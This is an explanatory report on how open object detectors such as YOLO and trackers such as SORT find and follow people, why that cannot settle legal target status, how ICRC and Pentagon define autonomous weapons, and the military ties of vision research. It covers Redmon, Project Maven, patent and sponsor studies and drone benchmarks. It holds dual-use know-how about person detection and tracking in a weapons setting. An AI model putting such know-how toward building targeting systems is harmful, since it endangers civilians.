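# Autonomous weapons and off-the-shelf computer vision: object detectors that find and follow people

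## How detectors find and follow people, and what counts as an autonomous weapon

An object detector is a computer model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a category, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Carmakers use detectors to spot pedestrians, and shops use them to count customers. Anyone can download good ones for free, and the smaller ones run on cheap computers. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for use against missiles, radars and other military hardware.

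Free object detectors are already trained to detect people. With a camera and a small computer, one of these models can keep a box around a person in live video. Whether a machine that uses this ability counts as an autonomous weapon depends mainly on who or what chose the target, which footage of the machine rarely shows. This section therefore explains what a detector's output contains and leaves out, then turns to the definitions that governments and the Red Cross use.

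### From labels to boxes

A classifier is a simpler model than a detector and assigns a label to a whole picture. Given a photograph of a street, it can output "person", but that label doesn't indicate where the person is or whether there are six of them. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) explains that classification requires determining whether a kind of object is present, while detection also requires locating it. The location is usually an upright rectangle called a bounding box, which is described by four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height.

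Early detectors were classifiers put to work many times over. Some slid a window across the image and ran the classifier at every stop. Others, such as a system named R-CNN, started from about 2,000 candidate regions per image, classified each region and then tidied up the results, which took more than 40 seconds for a single picture. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, replaced the whole chain with one neural network that goes from pixels to boxes in a single pass. They called it YOLO, after the title. (Joseph Redmon later gave up computer vision research, partly over its military uses.)

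The first YOLO works as follows. The software shrinks or stretches the image to 448 by 448 pixels and treats it as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so that each cell covers a square of 64 by 64 pixels. If the centre of an object falls inside a cell, that cell is responsible for it. For every cell the network outputs two boxes. Each box comes with its four coordinates and a confidence value, which Redmon and colleagues define as

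confidence = Pr(object) × overlap,

where Pr(object) is the estimated probability that the box holds any object at all, and overlap measures how well the box should fit that object. The cell also outputs one set of probabilities over the categories, twenty of them in the original, on the assumption that there is an object there: so much for "person", so much for "dog". That makes 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers per cell, and 98 boxes for the whole image.

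The software multiplies the two parts to get a score for "person". A box with confidence 0.6 in a cell where "person" has probability 0.9 scores 0.54. Whoever runs the detector sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. It would keep this box at a threshold of 0.5 but discard it at 0.6, and the output would then show no person there.

The score of 0.54 combines an estimate of whether the box contains a person with an estimate of how well the box fits, so it is not a 54 per cent chance that a person is there. Such scores are of little use when the image looks unlike the ones the model learned from. This is also true of later detectors, although they compute their scores differently.

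Neighbouring cells often produce boxes for the same object, especially a large one, so the software removes duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring "person" box, deletes other "person" boxes that overlap it heavily, then repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. This step added two to three points of accuracy in the first YOLO. But when two people stand close together, one partly behind the other, their boxes also overlap heavily, and the software can delete a real person's box as a duplicate. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still treats the step as part of how YOLO works, although the newest versions have dropped it.

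YOLO was attractive because it was fast enough for live video. The standard version handled 45 images a second on a single graphics card, and a slimmed-down version handled 155. YOLO also mistook patches of background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, a leading rival, which Redmon and colleagues attributed to the network processing the entire image at once. But it was less precise about where objects were. Each cell could output only two boxes and one set of category probabilities, so three people whose centres fell in the same 64-pixel square could not all get a box. Redmon and colleagues gave flocks of birds as an example of a hard case. They also reported trouble with objects in unusual shapes or arrangements, because the network learns to predict boxes from its examples.

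### Measuring overlap and accuracy

Researchers measure the overlap between two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The result, called intersection over union, ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for boxes that match exactly.

Suppose a human annotator has drawn a box around a pedestrian, 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, with an area of 5,000 pixels. The detector outputs a box of the same size, but 10 pixels too far to the right and 10 too low. The boxes share a region of 40 by 90, or 3,600 pixels, and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 3,600 = 6,400. The overlap is the shared area divided by the total area covered, 3,600 / 6,400, or about 0.56. If the detector's box were another 10 pixels lower, the overlap would be 3,200 / 6,800, or about 0.47. The two detector boxes would look much the same to a casual eye, but Lin and colleagues call an overlap of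 at least 0.5 the standard requirement for a correct detection, so only the first would count as correct.

The same error matters more for small figures. If the detector is off by 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the large pedestrian still gets an overlap of 0.84, but a distant one, 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, gets 0.42 and fails. Redmon and colleagues identify this as a flaw in their network's training, which penalised an error of a given size about equally in large and small boxes. The greater effect of errors on small figures also partly explains why people seen from high up are so hard to detect.

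Once there is a rule for what counts as a hit, a detector can be scored on precision, the share of its boxes that are right, and recall, the share of real objects it finds. In a set of images with ten people, a detector with a high confidence threshold might output eight boxes, six of them correct, for a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 60 per cent. With a lower threshold, it might output fourteen boxes, eight of them correct, which raises recall to 80 per cent but reduces precision to 57 per cent. Because of this tradeoff, no setting is simply "accurate". For a car that brakes for pedestrians, false alarms are more tolerable than misses. With a weapon, a false alarm may be a mailbox or a child, so whoever types the threshold into a settings file is deciding how much error is acceptable.

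Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number per category. Evaluators gradually loosen the threshold, record the precision at each level of recall, and take the average. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of that number over all categories. Current benchmarks usually also average over ten overlap requirements, from a lenient 0.5 to a very strict 0.95.

News stories and sales brochures tend to misuse mAP scores. An mAP of 57 does not mean that a detector finds 57 per cent of the people in a scene. Scores from different benchmarks also cannot be compared. The first YOLO scored 63.4 on PASCAL VOC, a 20-category test set. One of the best YOLO models of 2026 is far better, but it scores 57.5 because it is tested on a harder set under the stricter rule.

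### Why "person" comes ready-made

That harder set is COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, and it is why a newly downloaded detector already marks people. Lin and colleagues wanted photographs of ordinary scenes, cluttered and badly framed, with every object outlined. For categories, they looked for words people naturally use, such as "dog" rather than "mammal" or "German shepherd". They collected candidates from earlier datasets and lists of common words, and asked several children aged four to eight to name everything they saw. That gave 272 candidates, which the team cut to 91 by vote. The 2014 release covered only 80 because the team had not outlined the other eleven (hats and shoes were too numerous, hair brushes too rare). Standard detectors still come with 80 categories.

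"Person" was always likely to win that vote. People are also a common subject of photographs. Crowd workers outlined 886,000 objects in the training and validation images of the first release, and nearly 270,000 of them, about three in ten, were people. The team hired the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they worked more than 70,000 hours in total. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists the dataset's features as including 330,000 images, 1.5 million objects and 250,000 people with keypoints, which are marks on body parts such as elbows and knees. Models that estimate a person's pose learn from those marks.

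Nobody assembled the COCO dataset with weapons in mind. It has labels for ten kinds of animal but only one for people, so a detector trained on COCO alone cannot label someone as a soldier, a civilian, a medic or wounded.

A good COCO score is weak evidence that a detector works on dense gatherings. When a picture held more than ten to fifteen people, workers outlined that many and marked the rest as a "crowd", which the scoring ignores. Detectors also lose accuracy when images differ from those they learned from, a problem called domain shift. Lin and colleagues took a detector trained on PASCAL VOC and tested it on both datasets. Its average precision for "person" was 41.3 on PASCAL VOC and 17.5 on COCO, which has messier scenes. The score fell by more than half even though both datasets contain everyday photographs, mostly taken at eye level by amateurs. That detector predates the switch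 to neural networks, and modern ones lose less accuracy.

One remedy for domain shift is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of photographs already responds to edges, textures, limbs and outlines, and much of that carries over to a new task. Someone who wants it to work on X-ray images, or to mark a particular species of fish, therefore needs far fewer examples than the original builders did. Redmon and colleagues used the same principle when they trained most of their network as a classifier before converting it into a detector.

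Fine-tuning can add categories, but a category's name can mislead people about what the model detects. If a developer trained a model on pictures labeled "soldier", it would respond to whatever visual features those pictures share, which are likely to be camouflage cloth, helmets and perhaps the kind of landscape in the background. The model may well classify a hunter in a camouflage jacket as a soldier too.

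### The open detectors of 2025 and 2026

The best detectors currently come from two families, one of which descends from YOLO. The latest member of that family comes from Ultralytics, a company that also made several earlier versions. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes five sizes of the model, which score from 40.9 to 57.5 mAP on COCO. On an NVIDIA T4, a graphics processor for data centres, the smallest takes 1.7 milliseconds per image and the largest 11.8, or more than 80 images a second. The network is now trained to produce one box per object, so it no longer needs a separate step to remove duplicates. The team also changed how training treats very small objects, because in earlier versions the smallest ones could contribute nothing to what the network learned.

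The other family builds on the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and produces a set of boxes directly, without duplicates to remove. RF-DETR leads this family. *YOLO26*, an analysis from January 2026, includes a table in which the largest RF-DETR reaches 59.9 mAP and the next largest 58.5. Those two have their own licence, PML-1.0, while the version just below them, at 56.3, is under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Roboflow, which also makes RF-DETR. Ultralytics ranks its own model first when speed is taken into account. The scores are averaged over 80 categories, including toasters and giraffes, so a difference of two or three points is very little evidence of which model is better at detecting people.

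Portability probably matters more. Jocher and colleagues attribute YOLO's wide use in industry to its simple building blocks, which convert easily to run on phones and small embedded boards, whereas transformer models can need special treatment to run on them. This explanation is plausible, although it comes from a vendor describing its own product.

The larger recent change is the open-vocabulary detector, which takes a text description of what to find instead of relying on a fixed list. Developers train these detectors on images paired with language, so that a phrase and the matching region of a picture end up with similar numerical codes. The model then compares the code of a typed phrase with those of regions in a new image and draws boxes around the regions that match. Grounding DINO is a well-known example, and YOLO-World brought the method to real-time speeds. Ultralytics has its own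 version, YOLOE-26, which also accepts a sample picture in place of words. The largest YOLOE-26 model scores 40.6 with text prompts on LVIS, a benchmark with over a thousand categories, many of them rare. This score is not comparable with the COCO scores above.

A rule about which categories a model ships with would not cover a model that has no fixed categories, which is a problem for anyone considering regulation. If a user typed "enemy fighter", the model would return figures that resemble online pictures with similar captions, and these would not necessarily be enemy fighters. Jocher and colleagues note that text prompts work poorly when a short description cannot capture the object, as with industrial defects and fine biological distinctions. A person's status under the laws of war seems an even worse case, because much of what determines it is not visible in the image.

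### Keeping the same label on the same person

A detector processes each frame separately, so a ten-second video of two pedestrians produces several hundred unconnected boxes. A tracker is the software that links the boxes from one frame to the next. The standard textbook example is SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues designed to be about as simple as a tracker can be (*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, 2016). *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) reviewed five trackers and described SORT as the foundation of the rest.

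The tracker works entirely in pixels within the image. For each person it already follows, it holds a label (an arbitrary number), the last box, and an estimate of how fast that box is moving and growing. When a new frame arrives, the tracker predicts where each box should now be, assuming steady motion. It compares these predictions with the new detections by intersection over union and picks the set of pairings with the highest total overlap. If the prediction for person 7 overlaps one new box by 0.8 and another by 0.1, the first box normally gets label 7. The tracker then corrects its estimate of position and speed with a standard statistical tool, the Kalman filter, which weighs the prediction against the new measurement. It treats unmatched detections as candidates for new labels and drops labels that have no match.

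SORT takes very little computation. It ran at 260 frames a second on one core of an ordinary processor, not counting the detector. It uses only the position and size of the boxes and ignores the clothing, hair, face and gait that a human observer would rely on.

As a result, labels go wrong in two ways. First, a person can lose their label. If person 7 walks behind a parked van, the detector outputs no box, and in the published experiments SORT dropped a label after a single missed frame. When the person reappears, the tracker assigns a new number. Second, two people's labels can be swapped. If persons 7 and 8 cross paths, their boxes overlap for a few frames, and when they separate, the best overlap may pair 7's prediction with 8's body. The label 7 then follows the wrong person. Nothing in the output looks unusual, because the box is still on a pedestrian and the number has not changed.

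Bewley and colleagues counted such errors on eleven benchmark videos whose correct answers the organisers kept secret. SORT switched labels 1,001 times. NOMT, a much more complex tracker that also uses frames from slightly later in the video, switched them 442 times. Only 11.7 per cent of the people in the videos kept one label for at least four-fifths of their time on screen, and SORT tracked 30.9 per cent for less than a fifth of it. Most of the trouble began with the detector. There were 32,615 missed detections and 7,318 false ones. On a separate set of videos, replacing an older pedestrian detector with a neural network raised recall from 33.6 to 49.5 per cent and precision from 65.7 to 77.5 per cent, with no other change to the tracker.

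These figures are from 2016, and today's detectors would do much better. Many later trackers also compare people's appearance, which helps when someone disappears from view and comes back, but helps less when everyone wears the same uniform.

### Five steps that debate runs together

Press reports about drones that "recognise" or "hunt" people often use one verb for several different operations. Off-the-shelf vision software performs only some of them.

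1. Detecting a person: a box, the category "person", a score.
2. Following a person: the same label on that box from frame to frame.
3. Recognising an individual: establishing that this is a particular named human being.
4. Judging a person's legal status: whether the laws of war allow an attack on them at this moment.
5. Deciding to attack.

YOLO detects people, and SORT follows them, giving each tracked box a number that distinguishes it from the others but does not identify the person. Recognizing someone normally requires a second model that compares a face or another bodily trait with stored reference data. That model has its own errors and image quality requirements.

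Legal status is different in kind from the first three, and depends on a person's role and their conduct at the time. Under the rule of distinction, the parties to an armed conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only if, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants may not be attacked if they are *hors de combat*, which means out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands gains this protection in about two seconds, but a detector labels the soldier "person" both before and after.

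In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on a former Ranger platoon leader's experience to argue that soldiers infer intent from context and behaviour, whereas software compares pixels with statistical patterns. A child crouched beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window might be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air, where there is little clutter, but rejects them for close combat on the ground.

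The essay offers evidence for both sides, and its title partly reflects this. Its central incident is a human error. In Afghanistan in August 2009, radio intercepts, snipers with high-powered scopes and a machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. A defender of autonomy could reply that human judgement had every advantage that day and still failed, so the fair test is whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. Ramos proposes letting software flag contradictions and leaving the decision to a person. The underlying disagreement is about whether machines could ever infer intent reliably. Ramos cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of those who expect more data and computing power to make this possible. That disagreement hardly applies to the detectors described here, because they have no output for intent and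 a higher mAP would not add one.

Under the laws of war, a commander deciding whether to attack must establish the target's status, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions to reduce that harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of those laws, holds that these duties fall on humans. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), it argues that machines can carry out technical tasks, but that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment. It even objects to saying that a weapon "decides", because in its view whoever launched the weapon made the decision.

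### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" targets, meaning apply force to them, "without human intervention". After a human activates the weapon, it strikes when sensor information fits a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The organisation's main worry, stated in a newer position paper (ICRC, 2026), is that the user therefore "cannot determine in advance" who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

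A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies because anything of roughly the right weight can trigger it, and so do the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. The definition excludes autonomy in other functions, such as navigation or "locking on" to a target defined beforehand, and software that only advises a human. The ICRC also says that, with the major exception of mines, armed forces currently use autonomous weapons generally against military objects, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in.

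In this scheme, a COCO detector's "person" category, together with a confidence threshold, would serve as an extremely broad target profile. A weapon that used this profile would break with the practice of aiming at objects rather than people. Because the profile covers every person in view, it cannot by itself satisfy the rule of distinction.

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The definition, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they can act without further input. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the wording is almost the same as in the 2012 version, but drops the word "human" before "operator". This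 change matters less than it seems to, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

A separate category, which the ICRC does not use, is the semi-autonomous weapon, which may engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Much of what armies call terminal guidance belongs in this category, because a person chooses the target and the weapon steers itself over the last stretch.

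Neither category is forbidden. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and foreign leaders keep citing a nonexistent US rule that a human must be "in the loop" for every strike.

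The two definitions agree on the main test, which is whether a human or the machine picks the target, but they are much less helpful about weapons that could work either way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can find and track targets by itself, but according to the firm's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The same aircraft would change category if its owner changed the operating procedure, and nobody could tell from the wreckage which procedure had been in force.

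Tracking errors can make it unclear whether a weapon with an onboard person detector and tracker counts as autonomous. If a pilot picks out a person on a screen and the software only keeps track of that person, neither definition counts the weapon as autonomous. If the pilot sends it to a street and it attacks whichever person it detects there, both do. But if the pilot picks a person and the tracker swaps that person's label with someone else's as the two cross paths, the weapon heads for someone no operator selected. This could be called a malfunction of a semi-autonomous weapon, like a guided missile missing its target, or a case in which the machine selected the victim. Neither definition, as worded, clearly settles which description applies.

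Just Security describes a similar gap on a larger scale. In its example, operators launch a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which the American rules allow as a "specific target group", but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one, or how it would identify a given tank as part of the original formation. In the article's interpretation, the Pentagon's examples are too narrow to cover something like "any hostile soldier", but the exact limit is not clearly stated.

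The directive's wording may change. A presidential memorandum on military AI orders an update, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026 and gives the deadline as 90 days, so it passed in early September. CSIS wants the new text to treat the chain of software that finds and assigns targets as a weapon system. That would bring the American definition closer to covering the advisory tools that the ICRC's definition excludes.

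## YOLO's author leaves the field, and the military ties of vision research

Governments define an autonomous weapon by who picks its targets, but its vision software may come from people who never intended it for weapons. Joseph Redmon, the lead author of YOLO, worried publicly about this and then left computer vision because of it. Other people kept improving YOLO after he left.

### Redmon's withdrawal

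*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) presents the third version of the detector in a report full of jokes, and ends by asking what people will do with detectors now that they have them. Many of the people doing this research worked at Google and Facebook, and Redmon and Farhadi expected such companies to use it to harvest personal data. The other big funder was the military, and they commented sarcastically on its record of killing people with new technology. In a footnote to that comment, they disclosed that the US Office of Naval Research and Google funded their work. They hoped that most users were doing harmless things, such as counting zebras in a national park, but argued that researchers must at least consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it. The newsletter Import AI (2018) commented that systems like YOLO are so broadly useful that bad actors will use them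 too.

Redmon returned to the subject in a 2018 talk, *Computers can see. Now what?* According to *Code No Evil*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, he told the audience he had been "horrified" to learn that the US Army was using his algorithms to help battlefield drones track targets.

In February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing vision research. A new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors to describe the possible social consequences of their work, and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto had asked for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit on such grounds. Redmon offered his own experience. He wrote that he had loved the work, but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ...". Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*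 adds that he felt some humiliation at ever having believed that science was apolitical and research good whatever its subject. *Code No Evil* quotes him as saying that computer vision has "almost no upside and enormous downside risk", but in Synced's account he made that kind of complaint about facial recognition, a much narrower claim.

Redmon's colleagues disagreed about what he should have done. Grosse argued that predicting the effects of AI is difficult and calls for specialists, so researchers should not have to do it when they write papers. Redmon replied that difficulty was a bad reason to leave the thinking to somebody else. Kevin Zakka, then a master's student at Stanford, thought Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness, and others suggested that he stick to medical imaging.

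The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* said there would be no fourth YOLO, at least not from Redmon. Another team released one within months. Redmon had stopped his work, but other people already had copies of the code and the trained model. By August 2024, the survey *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) covered ten numbered versions and still called YOLOv3 the most popular.

He has since returned to vision research. He works at the Allen Institute for AI on software for environmental and humanitarian groups, and co-wrote *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a model for satellite imagery and similar data. *OlmoEarth v1.3* (Tseng, Bastani and colleagues, 2026), from October 2026, also lists him as an author. Armies want to analyse satellite images too, but the software company Voxel51 reports that the model's licence bars military use, a condition YOLOv3 did not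 have.

### Project Maven and Google

While Redmon was writing his footnote, Google was in trouble over the same technology. It had supplied AI for Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to detect objects automatically in drone footage because its analysts could not watch the footage fast enough. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) cites company emails leaked in 2018 that describe efforts to hide Google's role.

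Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest that spring. In June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) credit the staff campaign with slowing the company's move towards the military.

The programme kept growing. In May 2024 the software company Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the software, now called the Maven Smart System, to thousands of users at five of the US military's combatant commands (Albon (2024), *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. It also does more than its original task. Croxton (2026) reports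 in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands.

Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named the company among eight with agreements to provide AI on classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. Alex Turner, a researcher who tried to stop the deal from inside, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted the principles "haven't changed". The published list had changed, so Hassabis may have meant the values behind it.

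The contract's terms are known mainly from a BBC investigation, summarised in Wang's (2026) *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"). The Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Read literally, this permits an autonomous weapon as long as the oversight and control are "appropriate". The Pentagon's own weapons directive also relies on that word, and neither text defines it.

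Several people left over these contracts, including a Google director in June and Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, in October. Biddle (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori objected to existing military work rather than to a future AI catastrophe. Google told the BBC that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process, in line with its AI principles, and that staff can raise concerns safely.

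### From papers to patents

To find out how common connections like Maven are across vision research, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) traced papers into patents in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*. *Nature* published the finished study in 2025. They collected more than 19,000 papers published from 1990 to 2020 at CVPR, the field's most influential conference, and 23,000 patents that cited them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if its text contained at least one word from a list of indicators.

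Patents later cited 664 papers from the 1990s, and surveillance patents cited half of those. For the 2010s, the figures were 2,327 papers and 79 per cent. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents therefore rose from about 330 to about 1,840, a 5.5-fold increase. Most of that increase came from a 3.5-fold rise in the number of papers cited by any patent, and the rest from a 1.6-fold rise in the share cited by surveillance patents. The 79 per cent excludes papers that no patent cited.

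The team also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. They found that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans, according to the press release for the *Nature* version, carried in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. In the 2023 preprint, 68 per cent of the combined sample dealt specifically with bodies or body parts, and only 1 per cent dealt solely with non-human things.

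These high numbers depend on a broad definition of surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues define it as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people, which would include a car that brakes for pedestrians. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses a narrower category of algorithms, such as facial recognition, that could be used to watch individuals or groups, and notes that many of their applications are benign. A patent's owner may also never build the invention, and citing a paper does not prove that the invention depended on it. The study by Kalluri and colleagues, which did not count weapons, is therefore good evidence that people who want to watch others find vision research useful, but much weaker evidence about what they have gone on to build.

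Its observations about language seem harder to dispute. Many papers and patents include people when they say "objects". One paper about classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but the tiny labels in its first figure include "person", "people" and "person sitting". Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, says in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this wording makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. A vision researcher could fairly answer that "object" is a technical term for whatever is inside the bounding box. But a policymaker who searches for research on detecting people will miss much of it, because so much of it is called object detection.

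### Who sponsors the conferences

Garcia and Katirai examined the military and surveillance ties of vision research through its conference sponsors. They collected sponsors' names from 36 editions of the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, removed duplicates, and excluded universities, publishers and others that do not build vision technology. That left 469 companies and research institutes. They checked each one's website for military or surveillance uses, then searched the web, then compared the name with six public databases of arms makers and surveillance firms. They counted sponsors with both military and surveillance ties as military.

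Garcia and Katirai found military ties for 136 sponsors (29 per cent) and surveillance ties for another 70 (15 per cent), or 44 per cent in all. Some of the ties were obvious, such as those of Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Anduril. About 30 per cent of the sponsors with ties, roughly 60 organisations, did not advertise them, and the evidence came from journalists, funding records or the databases. Garcia and Katirai describe these sponsors as hiding their involvement. Some may be hiding it, but the same description would apply to a company that left a small defence contract off its website.

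Their best example of what sponsorship can reveal is a 2020 competition, with 151 participants, to make facial recognition fairer across gender and skin colour. AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, paid for the prizes (€1,000 for first place) and labelled the images. Its systems are used in the occupied Palestinian territories, where, Garcia and Katirai argue, making the software work better on darker faces also makes it better for controlling the people who live there. Entrants who thought they were working against discrimination could have learned about this use from the sponsor's name.

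Sponsorship shows that a company cares enough about the field to pay for access to its researchers, which gives researchers a reason to ask questions. It doesn't show that the company influenced any research, or that any paper ended up in a weapon. Garcia and Katirai say their data show correlation and cannot establish causation. The sums are also small. Sponsoring the 2020 European conference cost between £5,000 and £17,500, which is a cheap way for a large company to recruit. The 44 per cent figure also combines arms makers with firms for which defence is a sideline. Because the search favoured documents in English, it probably missed some ties elsewhere, which may partly explain why 38 per cent of American sponsors had military ties and only 9 per cent of Chinese ones did.

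Military money can also pay for work that few people would object to. Garcia and Katirai discuss NATO-funded research on finding buried landmines, some of it using drones to film trained honeybees. An army could use the same methods to clear a path for an attack.

### Does refusing help?

One person's refusal changes little if others can easily do the same work. By 2020 hundreds of people could improve a published detector, so Redmon's departure probably did not hinder the military. Google's staff had more leverage in 2018 because they acted together and their company had skills the Pentagon wanted and could not quickly find elsewhere, but they won only a delay and a promise that Google later withdrew. By 2026 OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and others had signed similar contracts, so a refusal by Google would have mattered less.

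Protest can have smaller effects. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori's protest helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The reversal doesn't limit how the Pentagon uses Google's models, but it may help outsiders learn more about that use.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue for refusal on grounds that do not depend on its effects. They borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of the "implicated subject", someone who contributes to a harmful system, or benefits from it, without controlling it. On this view, AI researchers have a responsibility to resist military uses because they are implicated in this way, even if others would take their place. They advise avoiding military funding where possible, including for basic research. They cite a study of Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023,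 which found that the Pentagon used some calls for "basic" work to seek long-term relationships with university researchers or the training of students for defence jobs. YOLO, a general-purpose detector with Navy funding, is the kind of military-funded research they advise against.

But this implicates nearly everyone in the field, so it does little to help an individual decide how much to give up. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that a tenured professor can risk more than a student on a visa and offer no general rule.

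Others think refusal is the mistake. If vision software could help a soldier tell a farmer with a shovel from a fighter with a rifle, keeping good researchers away from it might lead to more civilian deaths. Ramos, the essayist quoted earlier, wants infantry to have software that flags contradictory evidence before anyone fires, and that is military AI too. Some also argue that if a democracy's researchers abstain, it will face opponents whose researchers did not. Companies have an obvious interest in such arguments. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links Palantir's recent emphasis on protecting civilians to the difficulty of selling to a divided Washington. But that does not make the arguments wrong, and some of Google's critics accept part of them. Turner thinks Google can work with Western democracies without giving in to every US government demand.

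*Code No Evil* concludes that opting out may be less powerful than shaping the field from within. That depends on whether insiders have any say over how their work is used. Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind in the same month as Liguori, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI, and seemed to know little about how it was deployed. If that is right, an engineer who stays can make a model more reliable but cannot decide how it is used. The stronger case for staying would then be to influence the contract while the company is negotiating it, which Turner tried and failed to do.

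Publication norms would act earlier, before anyone can download the model. Redmon believed that facial recognition would not get developed if enough researchers took its risks seriously. That is conceivable for a technology with few uses its critics accept. Person detection is a much harder case, since the same paper may help a car to brake and a drone to follow someone, and its author usually cannot know which use will matter more. A statement of social impact does not stop publication either. The organisers of the AI for Peace workshop (2025) complained that the main machine-learning conferences had no formal place for researchers to discuss the weaponisation of their work, and pointed to biology and nuclear physics, which have argued about such things for longer. Redmon gave the opening keynote when the workshop met in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. (Garcia and Volokhova are both among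 the organisers of its second edition, at NeurIPS, so the sponsorship audit and the case for refusal come from overlapping circles.)

A more modest norm would be to describe likely uses honestly. *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (2026) introduces the word "sidepromising" for papers that justify a potentially harmful technology by a hypothetical benefit. Its first example is robotics research that cites search and rescue, because software that finds a lost hiker may work the same way when the aim is to watch or kill the person.

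## Finding people in drone footage: what the benchmarks show

Most of the photographs used to train detectors to recognize people show them at eye level. Drone cameras point down from tens of metres up, and a person may cover only a few dozen pixels. Researchers have measured the effect on accuracy mainly with VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures and videos from Tianjin University in China. Current detectors are much better at finding the cars in these pictures than the people.

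### The VisDrone benchmark

VisDrone began in 2018 as a yearly competition. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes the 10,209 still images and 263 video clips that the team shot in 14 Chinese cities with ordinary DJI camera drones. The drones flew at 30 to 100 metres, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ten years of research.

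Annotators sorted objects into ten categories, eight for vehicles (including bicycles) and two for people. Someone standing or walking counts as a "pedestrian". Anyone else, such as a person sitting on a bench or lying on the ground, counts as a "person", which later papers usually call "people".

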